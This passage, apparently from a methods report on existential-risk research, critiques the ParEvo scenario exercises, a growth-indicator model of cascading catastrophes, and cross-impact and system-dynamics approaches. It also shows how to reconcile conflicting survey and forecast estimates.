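| Extinct storylines | 20 | 25 |
| Surviving storylines | 11 | 9 |
| First-round paragraphs they grew from | 4 | 2 |

The surviving storylines are less varied than one might expect from their number. Each paragraph written in the last round ends a surviving storyline, so 11 writers produce 11 survivors even if the stories differ only in their final paragraph. The nine surviving storylines in the second exercise grew from only two first-round paragraphs. Halfway through, the facilitator worried that only one storyline would be left and considered giving the participants more direction, but the stories diverged again without it.

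A story's survival also doesn't show that participants found it convincing. If they had all chosen at random in every round, an average of two or three first-round paragraphs would still have had descendants at the end, close to the actual four and two. Davies (2024), in *Integrating foresight and evaluation*, acknowledges that the exercises have done little to explore why people choose one storyline over another. A facilitator could fix this by asking for a one-line reason with each choice.

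Davies and colleagues looked for themes that predicted survival in the second exercise. The best predictor, the idea that individual researchers bring about change, classified 72% of contributions correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62% of the time, and some of the theme's accuracy is probably luck, since it was the best of 35.

The participants' judgements are more informative, especially where they conflict. The biology experts gave opposite judgements of three storylines, two of which one expert considered the most desirable future and another the least. In the second exercise, participants gave opposite judgements of four storylines, three of them about likelihood. These judgements are only relative, so the most likely of 11 storylines could still be very improbable.

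Asking participants what surprised them also worked well. The biology experts hadn't expected assassinations of politicians or the return of smallpox, and someone noticed that no story included the collapse of the treaty banning biological weapons. The participants in the second exercise studied catastrophes for a living, and their most common surprise, with six mentions, was that the stories contained no major catastrophe.

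The facilitators found the stories slow to analyse because each exercise produced about 12,000 words of branching text. They also had too little time in the second exercise to discuss the conflicting judgements. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warns that taking part can be stressful and time-consuming, and advises organisers to plan the evaluation as an essential part of the exercise. Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024) note in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* that outsiders can't easily check the analysis because the platform's privacy policy restricts publication of the stories. Davies designed ParEvo himself, and the centre paid him for technical advice during the exercises, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so nobody knows whether an ordinary discussion would have produced the same ideas.

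Participants may also portray their own side too favourably. In a ParEvo exercise on the future of civil society, outside commentators found the stories "resoundingly hopeful", and some thought them unrealistically so, according to Solidarity Action Network's *From landscape mapping to scenario building*. Organisers can ask outsiders to comment between rounds, while the writers can still respond.

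### Whose judgement should count

Both Cambridge exercises relied on specialists. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this reliance is a problem across the field, because the values of a narrow group have shaped its methods. They call the field's most influential outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, however many people share it. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the far future. Few people are likely to hold all three beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

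These values enter the research through its definitions. Bostrom, for example, counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a world where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress belongs in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Researchers who accept this definition will see a permanent halt to technological progress as a danger in itself. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century but recommends research into safe AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development.

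They propose that researchers study the probability of extinction separately from how bad it would be and which futures are worth protecting. They also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider policies before governments adopt them, since citizens will bear the risks. They argue that this would make the field more accurate as well as fairer, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a less diverse group whose members are individually better.

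The claim about accuracy is the weakest part of the argument, because lay views are poor evidence on technical likelihoods. Hong and Page's problem-solvers can all recognise a better solution when somebody finds one, but nobody can recognise the correct probability of extinction. Diversity also makes an average more accurate only if people's errors point in different directions. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 2%. Three virologists answer 1%, 2% and 6%, which average 3%. Three members of the public answer 1%, 10% and 40%, which average 17%. The public's answers are more diverse but much less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public showed that lay estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked.

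Experts' estimates of extinction risk are also unproven, but that doesn't make lay estimates better. Cremer and Kemp's argument is much stronger when applied to values. A virologist knows more than a nurse about how a virus spreads, but not about whether stopping it would justify a lifetime of surveillance. Ordinary people also know some facts that specialists don't.

| Question | Whom to ask | Why |
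|---|---|---|
| Could this virus spread through the air? | Virologists | The answer depends on technical evidence |
| Would people obey a six-month quarantine? | People who would live under it, alongside researchers who study past epidemics | They know what they could afford and whom they trust |
| Would permanent dictatorship be as bad as losing half of humanity? | A broad cross-section of the public | Technical expertise can't settle it |
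| Should governments ban the research? | Citizens, after hearing experts | It depends on both the likely effects and how people value them |

Facts and values are easily confused. Cremer and Kemp note that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. A cautious participant might overestimate the chance of an accident, or know the chance and still find it unacceptable. A moderator can find out which by giving the group the experts' estimate, with its uncertainty, and asking who would still object. Those who drop their objection had disagreed about the likelihood, while those who still object may have a different view of which risks are worth taking.

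A ParEvo exercise could divide the work in the same way. Citizens and specialists would write the storylines together, a separate panel of experts would estimate how likely each step is, and groups of citizens would judge which outcomes they could accept.

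## Projecting growth indicators through the scenarios

A modeller projects an indicator at its past growth rate, then changes that rate from the year the scenario's disaster begins. To do this for an economic collapse, she has to put numbers on its size and duration, which people writing a storyline can leave out.

Undheim and Ahmad projected growth indicators through the five Stanford scenarios in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, and concluded that two or more coinciding hazards would be enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction. A reader can rebuild most of the calculation by hand and see how much of that conclusion comes from the assumptions.

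### How Undheim and Ahmad built the model

The compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly rate that would carry a series from its first value to its last:

CAGR = (last value / first value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

For example, an economy that doubles in 20 years has a CAGR of about 3.5%. Undheim and Ahmad originally wanted 64 indicators, but data were scarce and many indicators overlapped, so they settled on 19. The table gives the past growth rates they list.

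| Group | Indicators and their past yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Transistors per chip (41%), connected devices (11%), cost of reading DNA (−20%), submarine cables (16%), energy use (2%) |
| Governance | Geopolitical risk (10-year average), armed conflicts involving states (2%), quality of governance (0.5%), military spending as a share of GDP (−0.7%) |
| Economy | Patent applications (4%), trade as a share of GDP (1%), GDP (3.5%), industrial robots (no rate given) |
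| Society | Population (2%), migrants as a share of population (3%), human development (1%) |
| Environment and health | Carbon dioxide in the air (0.4%), wildlife populations (−2%), adult obesity (3%) |

They describe six dimensions of change, with health separate from ecology, but obesity is the only health indicator.

They then adjusted the growth rates to fit each scenario. A high shock changes a rate by 50%, a medium shock by 30% and a low shock by 10% at most. In most cases a negative shock only slows growth, so a high one would cut GDP growth from 3.5% to 1.75%.

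| Scenario | Change to the growth rates |
|---|---|
| Growth and Collapse | Up 50% from 2030 to 2050, then down 50% until 2075, with the worst effects in the first 5 to 7 years |
| Climate Cataclysm | Down 30% from 2040 to 2075, with a 50% shock in 2055 |
| Runaway AI | Up 50% from 2050 to 2075, but down 50% for social indicators |
| Synthetic Biology | Technology up 30% from 2030 to 2075; everything except technology and the economy down 50% from 2040 |
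| World War III | Down 50% from 2055, until GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070, then some recovery |

Next, they scaled the indicators from 0 to 1 and combined them into an index for each dimension, giving more weight to those they considered important, such as GDP in the economic index. To study cascades, they paired AI with synthetic biology, climate with AI, and Growth and Collapse with climate, adding a governance crisis to the last pair. In these combinations, the indices fall and barely recover before 2075. For a "monster scenario", in which the disasters of all five scenarios happen, they also multiplied the decline by 1.1 to 1.3.

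In each single scenario, GDP either keeps growing or returns to at least its 2025 level by 2075, although trade may take longer. In the combined scenarios, there is little or no recovery by then. Undheim and Ahmad point out that even the monster scenario does not end in extinction.

### What the shocks do to world GDP

A simplified version with GDP alone gives an idea of how large these shocks are. Set GDP in 2025 to 1, let it grow by 3.5% a year until 2050, and then apply a new rate *r* for 25 years:

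GDP in 2075 = 1.035²⁵ × (1 + *r*)²⁵

The article doesn't list the negative rates for the combined scenarios, so the −1.75% below is an assumption, made by reversing the sign of the halved rate.

| Case | Growth after 2050 | GDP in 2075 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 3.5% | 5.6 |
| Growth halves | 1.75% | 3.6 |
| Growth reverses | −1.75% | 1.5 |
| The decline is 1.3 times as fast | −2.275% | 1.3 |

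None of these cases involves extinction. In the worst one, GDP falls by 44% from its 2050 peak. That would be a terrible depression, but the world would still produce about a third more than in 2025. The multiplier would have to be 1.9 instead of 1.3 to bring GDP back down to its 2025 level, and about 11 to bring it down to 1% of that level.

Even a fall that steep wouldn't show that humanity was dying out. World output in 1900 was less than a twentieth of today's, and about 1.6 billion people lived on it. Undheim and Ahmad claim that three to five catastrophes could lead towards extinction "based on economic decline alone", but that would require the decline to kill people, and their model doesn't include that step.

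### Where the numbers and the stories come apart

Because each shock is a percentage of past growth, the same disaster affects indicators very differently. A high negative shock that lasts 25 years leaves the quality of governance 6% below its trend, GDP 35% below and the number of transistors per chip 98% below. The effect on governance is small only because governance had been improving slowly, which makes the method unrealistic for a disaster like nuclear war.

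The shocks can also be far too small to produce the changes a scenario describes. In Growth and Collapse, fusion power multiplies energy output by 1,000 by 2050. A high positive shock raises the growth of energy use from 2% to 3% a year, so energy use grows by a factor of only 1.8 between 2030 and 2050. In Climate Cataclysm, only a fifth of the 2025 population remains in 2075. If population growth slows by the percentages in the table, the population doubles instead.

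Some indicators also move in the wrong direction. If a world war halves the growth of every indicator, armed conflicts increase more slowly during the war, and wildlife disappears half as fast as before. Undheim and Ahmad may have reversed such indicators, but they don't list which ones. They say to invert an exponential curve by taking its logarithm, but the logarithm of a rising curve still rises. Subtracting each scaled value from 1 would work better.

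Scaling an indicator from 0 to 1 can make a decline look worse than it is. Suppose GDP rises from 1 in 2025 to 2.36 and then falls to 1.52. If 0 is the lowest value and 1 the highest, the final value is plotted at 0.38. The curve drops by 62%, but GDP drops by only 36%. If the curve fell to 0, GDP would only be back at its 2025 level. Charts of scaled indicators should therefore also show the original units.

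The dates and sizes of the events also vary within the article:

| Event or assumption | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| First synthetic-biology leak | 2047 in the scenario's own text | 2037 in the table of assumptions and the combined stories |
| Drought that halves food production | 2055 in the climate scenario | About 2050 in the combined stories |
| Energy disaster | 2050 in the Growth and Collapse model | 2071 in the story that adds climate change |
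| Extra damage in the monster scenario | 30% | 10% to 30% |

The earlier date for the leak would at least explain the food crisis that starts in 2040, which comes before its cause if the later date is right. But a reader can't tell which date the curves are based on.

The World War III scenario has a more serious problem, because GDP collapses in it and the 50% shock would only slow growth. If GDP grows at 3.5% a year until 2055, it reaches 2.8 times its 2025 level. It then has to shrink by 16% a year to be 80% below its 2025 level by 2070. Undheim and Ahmad must have imposed the collapse separately. They also have GDP barely regain its 2025 level by 2075, which requires growth of 38% a year for five years. Japan's economy grew by about 10% a year in its fastest decade after the Second World War, and in this scenario the recovery happens during a collapse of government and severe stagflation.

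### How many hazards are enough

The article gives three answers to its main question, which is how many hazards it takes before severe impacts begin. The answer is two or more in the conclusion, three to five with a "modest interaction effect" in the abstract, and five to seven in the discussion if two catastrophes do only twice the damage of one.

These answers can all be right under different assumptions about how hazards interact. Suppose each hazard alone destroys 10% of world output, and the damage counts as severe when it reaches 50%. Every pair of hazards that happens together also destroys some extra output, because each makes the other worse. With *n* hazards there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the total loss in percentage points is

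10*n* + extra loss per pair × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

| Extra loss for each pair | Hazards needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 3 |
| 30 points | 2 |

The choice of interaction therefore nearly determines the answer. Undheim and Ahmad write that they adjusted historical patterns for "measured interaction effects", but they give no measurement of any interaction, such as how much a pandemic worsens a war.

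The published combinations also don't show where the threshold is. Not counting the added governance crisis, they contain either two scenarios or all five. The article has no charts for the ten possible combinations of three scenarios or the five combinations of four. A count of seven is even harder to interpret, because there are only five scenarios, though one of them contains two leaks.

The researchers also claim support for their hypothesis that two or more hazards would drastically increase the odds of an existential catastrophe. But the model takes the disasters as assumptions, so it can only compare the size of losses, not estimate odds.

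### Recovery and the Great Depression

Undheim and Ahmad's projections restate their assumptions about recovery. Drawing on the Great Depression, which cut American output by nearly 30%, they assumed that a shock lasts about a decade, with the worst effects in the first five to seven years. They then report that the world would recover from any single catastrophe within 25 years. For the combined scenarios, they assumed almost no rebound and report that the world doesn't recover.

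The Depression is also a poor guide to most of their disasters. It closed factories and banks, but the buildings, farmland and workers were still there when demand returned. After a nuclear war, many of them would be gone. The researchers acknowledge that governments also helped the recovery, but in several of their scenarios governments collapse.

They cite other evidence they could have used to set a range. After wars between 1970 and 2008, foreign investment took 4.5 years on average to recover, but anywhere from 1 to 19 years in individual cases. A modeler could at least test both extremes. Even 19 years may be too short for a world war, because the investors in those cases lived in countries the war hadn't damaged.

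### Why falling GDP can't stand in for deaths

One of the studies that Undheim and Ahmad cite for their Depression assumptions should have made them doubt GDP as a measure of harm. *Life and death during the Great Depression*, by Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009), compared economic growth with American mortality from 1920 to 1940. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932, during the worst of the slump, according to *Study*, a news report on their work in The University Record.

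That doesn't mean the slump saved lives. A later study of American cities, described in LSHTM's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, linked bank failures to more suicides and fewer road deaths, but found no significant effect on 30 other causes of death. On either account, deaths didn't rise sharply despite the huge fall in output.

Conversely, GDP can understate a catastrophe. Farming produces about 4% of world GDP, so a drought that destroyed half of all food would at first reduce GDP by about 2%, measured at pre-drought prices, even though it could starve billions of people. A model that tracks GDP would show a mild recession until the famine affected the rest of the economy.

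### The case for a simple model

Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of these limits. They describe the model as a set of if-then conditions rather than a prediction. They concede that they modelled only the effects on economic growth, didn't follow the chains of cause and effect, and kept some growth rates that are unrealistic over decades. They also ask future researchers to model mortality.

They expect a fuller model to project worse outcomes because it would include more interactions. It might, but some interactions reduce damage. For example, a depression cuts carbon emissions, and closed borders can slow the spread of a disease.

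They considered complex system models and decided against them mainly because the results would be hard to interpret. This is a good reason. A reader who can follow 19 curves is better placed to find a mistake than one who faces thousands of equations. But she needs the weights, the negative growth rates and the interaction effects to check anything, and the published article still has a placeholder where the link to the data should be. (It promises the raw data to anyone who asks.)

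For later work, they suggest using 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many indicators, and think a true simulation might need supercomputers that don't exist yet. More indicators would make the model harder to read without solving its main problem. Nineteen indicators form 171 pairs that could interact, while 1,900 form about 1.8 million, and researchers would have to find a value for each interaction that matters. A smaller model with better links between its parts would be more useful.

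### Vary the assumptions

The easiest fix is to label each number's source. *A Global Systems Perspective on Food Demand, Deforestation and Agricultural Sustainability* (2025) sorts its parameters into four groups: measured from data, taken from the literature, calibrated to match observations, or set by hand. In the Stanford model, past GDP growth is measured and the length of a slump comes from the literature. The 50% shock and the 1.3 multiplier appear to be set by hand, so they need the most testing.

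In a one-at-a-time test, the modeller changes a single assumption and keeps the others constant. This is easy to explain but can miss interactions between them. In a global sensitivity analysis, she varies all the assumptions together. *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) warns that some of the combinations may be impossible in reality, so she should inspect the strangest ones before trusting the results.

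The GDP example is small enough to fully vary both the year growth reverses and the multiplier on the decline. The table gives GDP in 2075, relative to 2025, for each combination.

| Decline begins | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.3 | Multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 2050 | 1.52 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 2060 | 2.56 | 2.36 | 1.95 |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the starting year accounts for about 90% of the variance in the results and the multiplier for about 10%. Ten years of uncertainty about a date, such as that of the synthetic-biology leak, could therefore matter more than the interaction between disasters. Different ranges would give different shares, so the modeller has to justify the ranges as well.

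This kind of analysis doesn't need a supercomputer, even for larger models. *Generalized modeling of empirical social-ecological systems* (2015) applied it to a model of the Baltic Sea with more than 100 parameters, and the computation was fast. The paper recommends global analysis because a local test can be uninformative when a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs.

Randomly varying a scenario's parameters doesn't test its premise. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) developed scenarios for the next 1,000 years and ran each one 200 times with varied parameters. The "Big Brother" civilisation collapsed nearly ten times per run on average, while "Golden Age" never collapsed. But Golden Age assumes a world without scarcity, so the lack of collapses follows from its premise. To test that premise, the modeller would have to let scarcity return in some runs.

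She should also publish the interaction term. In the opening example of a cascade, where a drought and a war together cut output by 25% instead of 15%, the interaction term is 10 percentage points. The report can give the result with no interaction, with the best estimate, and with the smallest value that would change the conclusion. Readers who find that last value implausible can then see where they disagree.

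### Model food and deaths

A rough food model needs only a few numbers. Suppose the world harvests 100 units of grain a year. People eat 60, and the other 40 go to animals and fuel. Another 30 units are in storage. A drought then cuts the harvest to 50.

If people get the whole harvest, they are 10 units short each year, and the stores cover the gap for three years. If animals and fuel keep their 40% share, people get only 30 units and the stores run out after one year. This example ignores the food value of meat. The number of deaths depends on who gets the grain and whether countries with a surplus sell it. A GDP curve can't represent these decisions, but players could make them in a game.

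The next step is to connect hunger to the death rate. HANDY, a simple model of how societies use up resources, has a normal death rate and a higher one for famine. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) tested normal rates of 0.5% to 1.5% a year and famine rates of 5% to 9%. If births stay at 2% of the population a year, a famine from 2050 to 2075 would shrink the population to between 47% and 16% of its starting size. A 25-year famine is an extreme assumption, but the model at least estimates the outcome existential risk researchers care about.

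### Cross-impact analysis

Undheim and Ahmad decided in advance which disasters happen together. Cross-impact analysis is a way to estimate how likely such combinations are. Experts give each event a starting probability, then judge how much each event would change the probability of the others.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer had used the idea in a game called Future, and in 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned it into a computer program. As the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method* explains, the program picks an event at random, determines whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It does this for every event, then repeats the whole process many times and counts the outcomes.

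The calculation for two events can be done by hand. Suppose the panel gives a global drought a 20% chance and a world war 10%, but thinks a drought would raise the chance of war to 25%. The probability of both is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, compared with 2% if the two events were independent.

As with other conditional estimates, the organisers should check that the answers are consistent. Here, the chance of war without a drought has to be 6.25%.

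Judgements about pairs of hazards don't determine the probability of larger combinations. Suppose three hazards each have a 10% chance, and if one happens, each of the others has a 50% chance. Each pair then has a 5% chance of happening together, but all three together could have any probability from 0% to 5%. If the study's conclusion depends on triple disasters, the organisers have to ask about them directly or report the whole range.

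Some versions of the method avoid probabilities and look for combinations whose parts support one another. Broll and Blumberg, in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, reduced many driving factors to four consistent energy scenarios up to 2050, with little effort from their experts. This works well for choosing scenarios, but *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that it is a problem for assessing risk. Risk analysts usually want an estimate that may be too high but not too low, and a list of consistent scenarios can't provide one. The paper's version uses experts' statements to set limits on the probabilities of all possible combinations. In the example above, a cautious analyst would report 5% for the triple disaster.

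A Delphi panel can supply the judgements. *Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis* (2011) combines the two methods to build a working model from a set of important events. Five events require five starting probabilities and 20 conditional ones, which is manageable. Twenty events would require 400 probabilities, more than most panellists could estimate carefully.

### System dynamics

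A system dynamics model consists of stocks, such as people or farmland, and flows that change them, such as births or soil loss. The stocks also affect the flows, which creates feedback loops. The best-known example is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. The model includes mortality and food per person, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021).

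*Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes a loop in World3 in which industrial output supports population growth but also causes pollution, which reduces food production and so slows population growth. A modeller can use loops like this to calculate the amplification instead of choosing a multiplier.

Suppose a 10% fall in industrial output reduces fertiliser and so cuts food production by 5%. Hungry workers then produce less, which cuts industrial output by another 4%. Each trip round the loop adds 40% of the previous loss, so the total fall is

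10% / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7%

The loop has multiplied the original loss by about 1.7. Undheim and Ahmad's multiplier of 1.3 corresponds to a loop in which each pass adds 23% of the previous pass's loss. If each pass added 90%, the multiplier would be 10, so a small error in estimating the strength of a strong loop can change the projected result from a recession to a collapse.

World3 had the same problem with sensitive parameters. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) recounts that critics in 1976 found some so sensitive that the modellers must have tuned them to get the published results. It adds that World3 was an exploratory model of ideas, but that its makers presented it as more scientific than that and critics attacked it as a prediction. The Stanford model's confident answer of "two or more" leaves it open to the same attack.

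Researchers have since compared World3's scenarios with real-world data, and at first found the closest match with a scenario that ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) checked four scenarios and found that two fitted the data best, only one of which ends in collapse.

*Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) calibrates World3 by numerical optimisation, in which a computer searches for the parameter values that best match a chosen target. It also uses optimisation to search for the best policy under a stated objective, whereas earlier users mostly compared policies by hand. This could help a team find which measures prevent a collapse at the lowest cost. But a policy may score best only because of a mistake in the model, so a person should check why it works.

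Calibrating a model to past data can't show which projection is right, because very different models can fit the same data. If the use of a resource grows by 3% a year, a stock equal to 100 years of present use runs out in about 46 years. A stock twice as large lasts only 19 years longer. Data from before the shortage could fit models with either stock size equally well. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), the parameters likewise determine whether the population collapses or settles at a steady level. Raising one parameter only delays the collapse, while raising another produces a larger population and then a more abrupt fall.

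World3 also covers slow pressures better than sudden disasters. It does not model wars, and *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) proposes adding AI, but through the pollution from data centres. A team that wants to include a laboratory leak or a nuclear exchange has to introduce it from outside the model.

A cross-impact simulation could supply those events. It would randomly select which hazards happen and in what order, and a small model of food, industry and population would then calculate the losses, including deaths. This model might need only a dozen equations, few enough to print in full, and an ordinary laptop could run it thousands of times with different assumptions.

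## Combining the findings when methods agree and when they conflict

To compare a set of probabilities, a game log and a projected curve, researchers first have to turn them into short claims that more than one method could support or contradict, such as "a leak would probably become public within a week". They can then build a table with one row per claim and one column per method.

### Laying the results side by side

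Each cell of the table gets one of four marks:

- Agrees: the method supports the claim with evidence of its own.
- Conflicts: the method gives evidence against the claim.
- Silent: the method has produced no result on the claim.
- Not independent: the method supports the claim, but the researchers had already built the claim, or something close to it, into the method.

Two people should fill in the table separately, note the evidence for each mark, and discuss the cells where they differ. They should apply the "silent" label strictly, because it is tempting to count a planned focus group as mild support for whatever the other methods found.

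The table below for the Stanford study has no column for the scenarios. Their writers invented the endings, so a scenario can suggest a claim but isn't evidence for it.

| Claim | Survey | Indicator model | Literature review | Focus groups and games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is already a serious danger by 2075 | Conflicts | Agrees | Silent | Silent |
| Extinction is a serious danger by 2225 | Agrees | Silent | Silent | Silent |
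| AI combined with biotechnology is especially dangerous | Not independent | Not independent | Silent | Silent |
| Medium-sized risks can endanger whole systems | Not independent | Silent | Agrees | Silent |
| The world would recover from any single catastrophe within 25 years | Silent | Not independent | Silent | Silent |

The first row follows the researchers' own summaries of their results. The fourth comes from Undheim, who reports that both the survey and the literature review support considering a wider range of risks. But the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had told people on the survey's web page that researchers miss "destructive systemic trajectories" when they study risks separately, so respondents who agreed may only have been repeating this. The model provides no evidence about medium-sized risks because it includes only huge ones.

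No row has two independent methods that agree, so the study has not yet triangulated any of these claims. Twelve of the 20 cells contain no findings, and running the planned focus groups would fill some of them cheaply.

### The Stanford conflict over 2075

The 145 respondents did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but Undheim and Ahmad concluded from their model that two or more hazards would put the world on a path towards extinction by then. Before deciding which to believe, a team should look for reasons why both could be right.

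| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The two results concern different outcomes | Write out the outcome and the date for each |
| The model assumes disasters whose probability respondents had to judge | Ask how likely two hazards are, then how likely extinction would be after them |
| The decline would take longer than 50 years | Run the model beyond 2075 |
| The modellers exaggerated the interactions | Run the model without any |
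| Respondents forgot that hazards can combine | Ask a random half of them about combinations first |
| Respondents understood "relevant" differently | Ask for a probability |

The published work is enough for several of these checks. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad say they modelled steep declines like those that ended past civilisations, not necessarily declines to extinction. The model therefore gives no extinction date that respondents could have contradicted.

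The model also starts from disasters that respondents may have thought unlikely. Suppose a respondent sees a 5% chance of two such hazards by 2075 and, if they occur, a 10% chance that they cause extinction by then. Her overall probability of extinction from these hazards is 0.5%, so she could accept the modellers' conclusion and still not worry much about extinction by 2075. Undheim and Ahmad leave open the hypothesis that existential catastrophes are "exceedingly rare, possibly inconceivable in the foreseeable future".

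A slow decline could explain why respondents worried more about 2225, but running the simplified model for longer doesn't produce an extinction unless the modellers also add deaths. In that model, GDP peaks in 2050 and then shrinks by 1.75% a year, which leaves it at about 11% of its 2025 level in 2225. If it shrank 1.3 times as fast, it would be at about 4%, still more than the world produced in 1900.

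The interactions largely determine how many hazards it takes to cause severe damage. The Cascade Institute offers a more open way to set these interactions. Its team filled a matrix with more than 1,800 numerical judgements of how each possible state of the world in 2040, such as a type of political system, would affect the others. Many of these judgements may be wrong, but a critic can change a disputed entry and see whether the result changes, which she can't do with a single multiplier for all disasters.

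The respondents probably considered combinations, since they were especially concerned about AI and biotechnology together. It is unclear from the published abstract what they meant by "relevant", and one person might dismiss a 2% risk as irrelevant while another would find it terrifying.

The most likely explanation is that the results answer different questions. The team should replace the first row with two narrower claims. "Humanity will probably survive beyond 2075" gets "agrees" for the survey and "silent" for the model. "Several catastrophes around 2050 would cause a depression that lasts past 2075" gets "silent" for the survey and "not independent" for the model, because the modellers assumed almost no recovery. The table then shows neither conflict nor agreement between the two methods.

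A source outside the project can fill part of the gap. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes from the research literature that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. This conclusion fits the survey better than it fits a loose reading of the model. It is only partly independent of the survey, because some respondents may have read the same literature.

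### One million deaths or extinction

The 2026 Delphi survey seems to conflict with the persuasion tournament. The Delphi panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including a 21.5% chance for dangerous AI capabilities. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI at about 3%.

| | Delphi survey | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to rights or democracy | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive |
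| Deadline | Late 2030 | 2100 |
| Assumption | No additional safeguards against AI risks | None; forecasters allowed for any safeguards they expected |
| Reported figure | Mean | Median |
| Answers collected | Late 2025 | 2022 |

An expert could give both answers without contradicting herself, because very few events that kill a million people would cause extinction. Since extinction would itself kill more than a million people, her answers would conflict only if she gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe by the same date.

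The choice of average matters too. If seven panellists answer 1% and three answer 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 18.7%. A team should therefore calculate the same type of average for both studies before comparing them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a closer comparison, with forecasting tournaments that produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of AI causing a catastrophe (about 800 million deaths) by 2030. The Delphi figure of 21.5% has the same deadline but is still at least 60 times as high.

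The different thresholds could explain much of this gap. Suppose the chance that a disaster exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, which is roughly the pattern for deaths in past wars. A disaster with 800 times as many deaths would then be about 28 times (√800) less likely, which reduces 21.5% to 0.76%. If half of the original 21.5% came from financial losses or political harm without a million deaths, the figure would be 0.38%, close to the top of the tournaments' range.

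This calculation shows only that the definitions could explain the gap, because a team with two adjustable assumptions can make almost any pair of estimates match. AI disasters may not follow the pattern of wars, and the lowest tournament estimate, 0.01%, would still be 38 times smaller.

The panels may also hold different views of the risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The panels also answered three years apart, and in that time AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected. To separate these causes, researchers could ask one new panel for the probabilities of 1 million deaths, 800 million deaths and extinction, each by 2030 and by 2100. If the panel's six answers resemble those of the old studies, the definitions explain most of the gap. If they don't, the next step is to compare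 who answered and when.

### Is varied evidence stronger?

Triangulation assumes that evidence from different methods supports a claim more strongly than the same amount of evidence from one method. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that this isn't always true. In their model, a reliable source reports the truth, an unreliable one answers at random, and the researcher doesn't know which kind she has.

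Suppose the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and each source has a 20% chance of being reliable. The table gives the probability that the claim is true after two positive answers.

| What an unreliable source does | Both answers from one source | Answers from two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes at random 20% of the time | 64% | 56% |
| Answers yes at random 60% of the time | 30% | 33% |
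| Answers yes 20% of the time, then repeats its first answer | 36% | 56% |

One source wins in the top row because an unreliable source would answer yes twice only 4% of the time. Two positive answers are therefore good evidence that the source is reliable. With two sources, each answer reveals less about the other source's reliability. If ρ is the chance that a source is reliable and *a* the chance that an unreliable one answers yes, one source gives stronger support when

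(1 − ρ)(1 − *a*) > 1/2

In the top row this product is 0.64, and in the middle row it is 0.32.

The exception is unlikely to help researchers who study catastrophes, because their sources don't usually err at random. A pessimistic panel will be pessimistic again next month, and a model with an exaggerated growth rate will give the same wrong answer on every run. The bottom row, where two sources are clearly better, is closer to this situation. François Claveau made this objection in 2013, showing that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources have a consistent bias, although partial increases in independence don't always help.

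Another limit of Bovens and Hartmann's examples is that all the answers are positive. Jacob Stegenga argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that evidence from several methods often conflicts. He distinguishes inconsistent results, which contradict each other, from incongruous ones, which are hard to compare. The Stanford survey and model are incongruous because the survey concerns the date of extinction and the model concerns the size of the economy.

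In a later paper, Stegenga drew on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that no rule for combining evidence can meet several reasonable conditions at once. Suppose three methods rank the causes of a future pandemic:

| Method | Most likely | Second | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Accident | Attack | Natural outbreak |
| Game | Attack | Natural outbreak | Accident |
| Model | Natural outbreak | Accident | Attack |

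Two of the three methods rank an accident above an attack, two rank an attack above a natural outbreak, and two rank a natural outbreak above an accident. Taking the majority view on each pair therefore doesn't produce a consistent ranking of the three.

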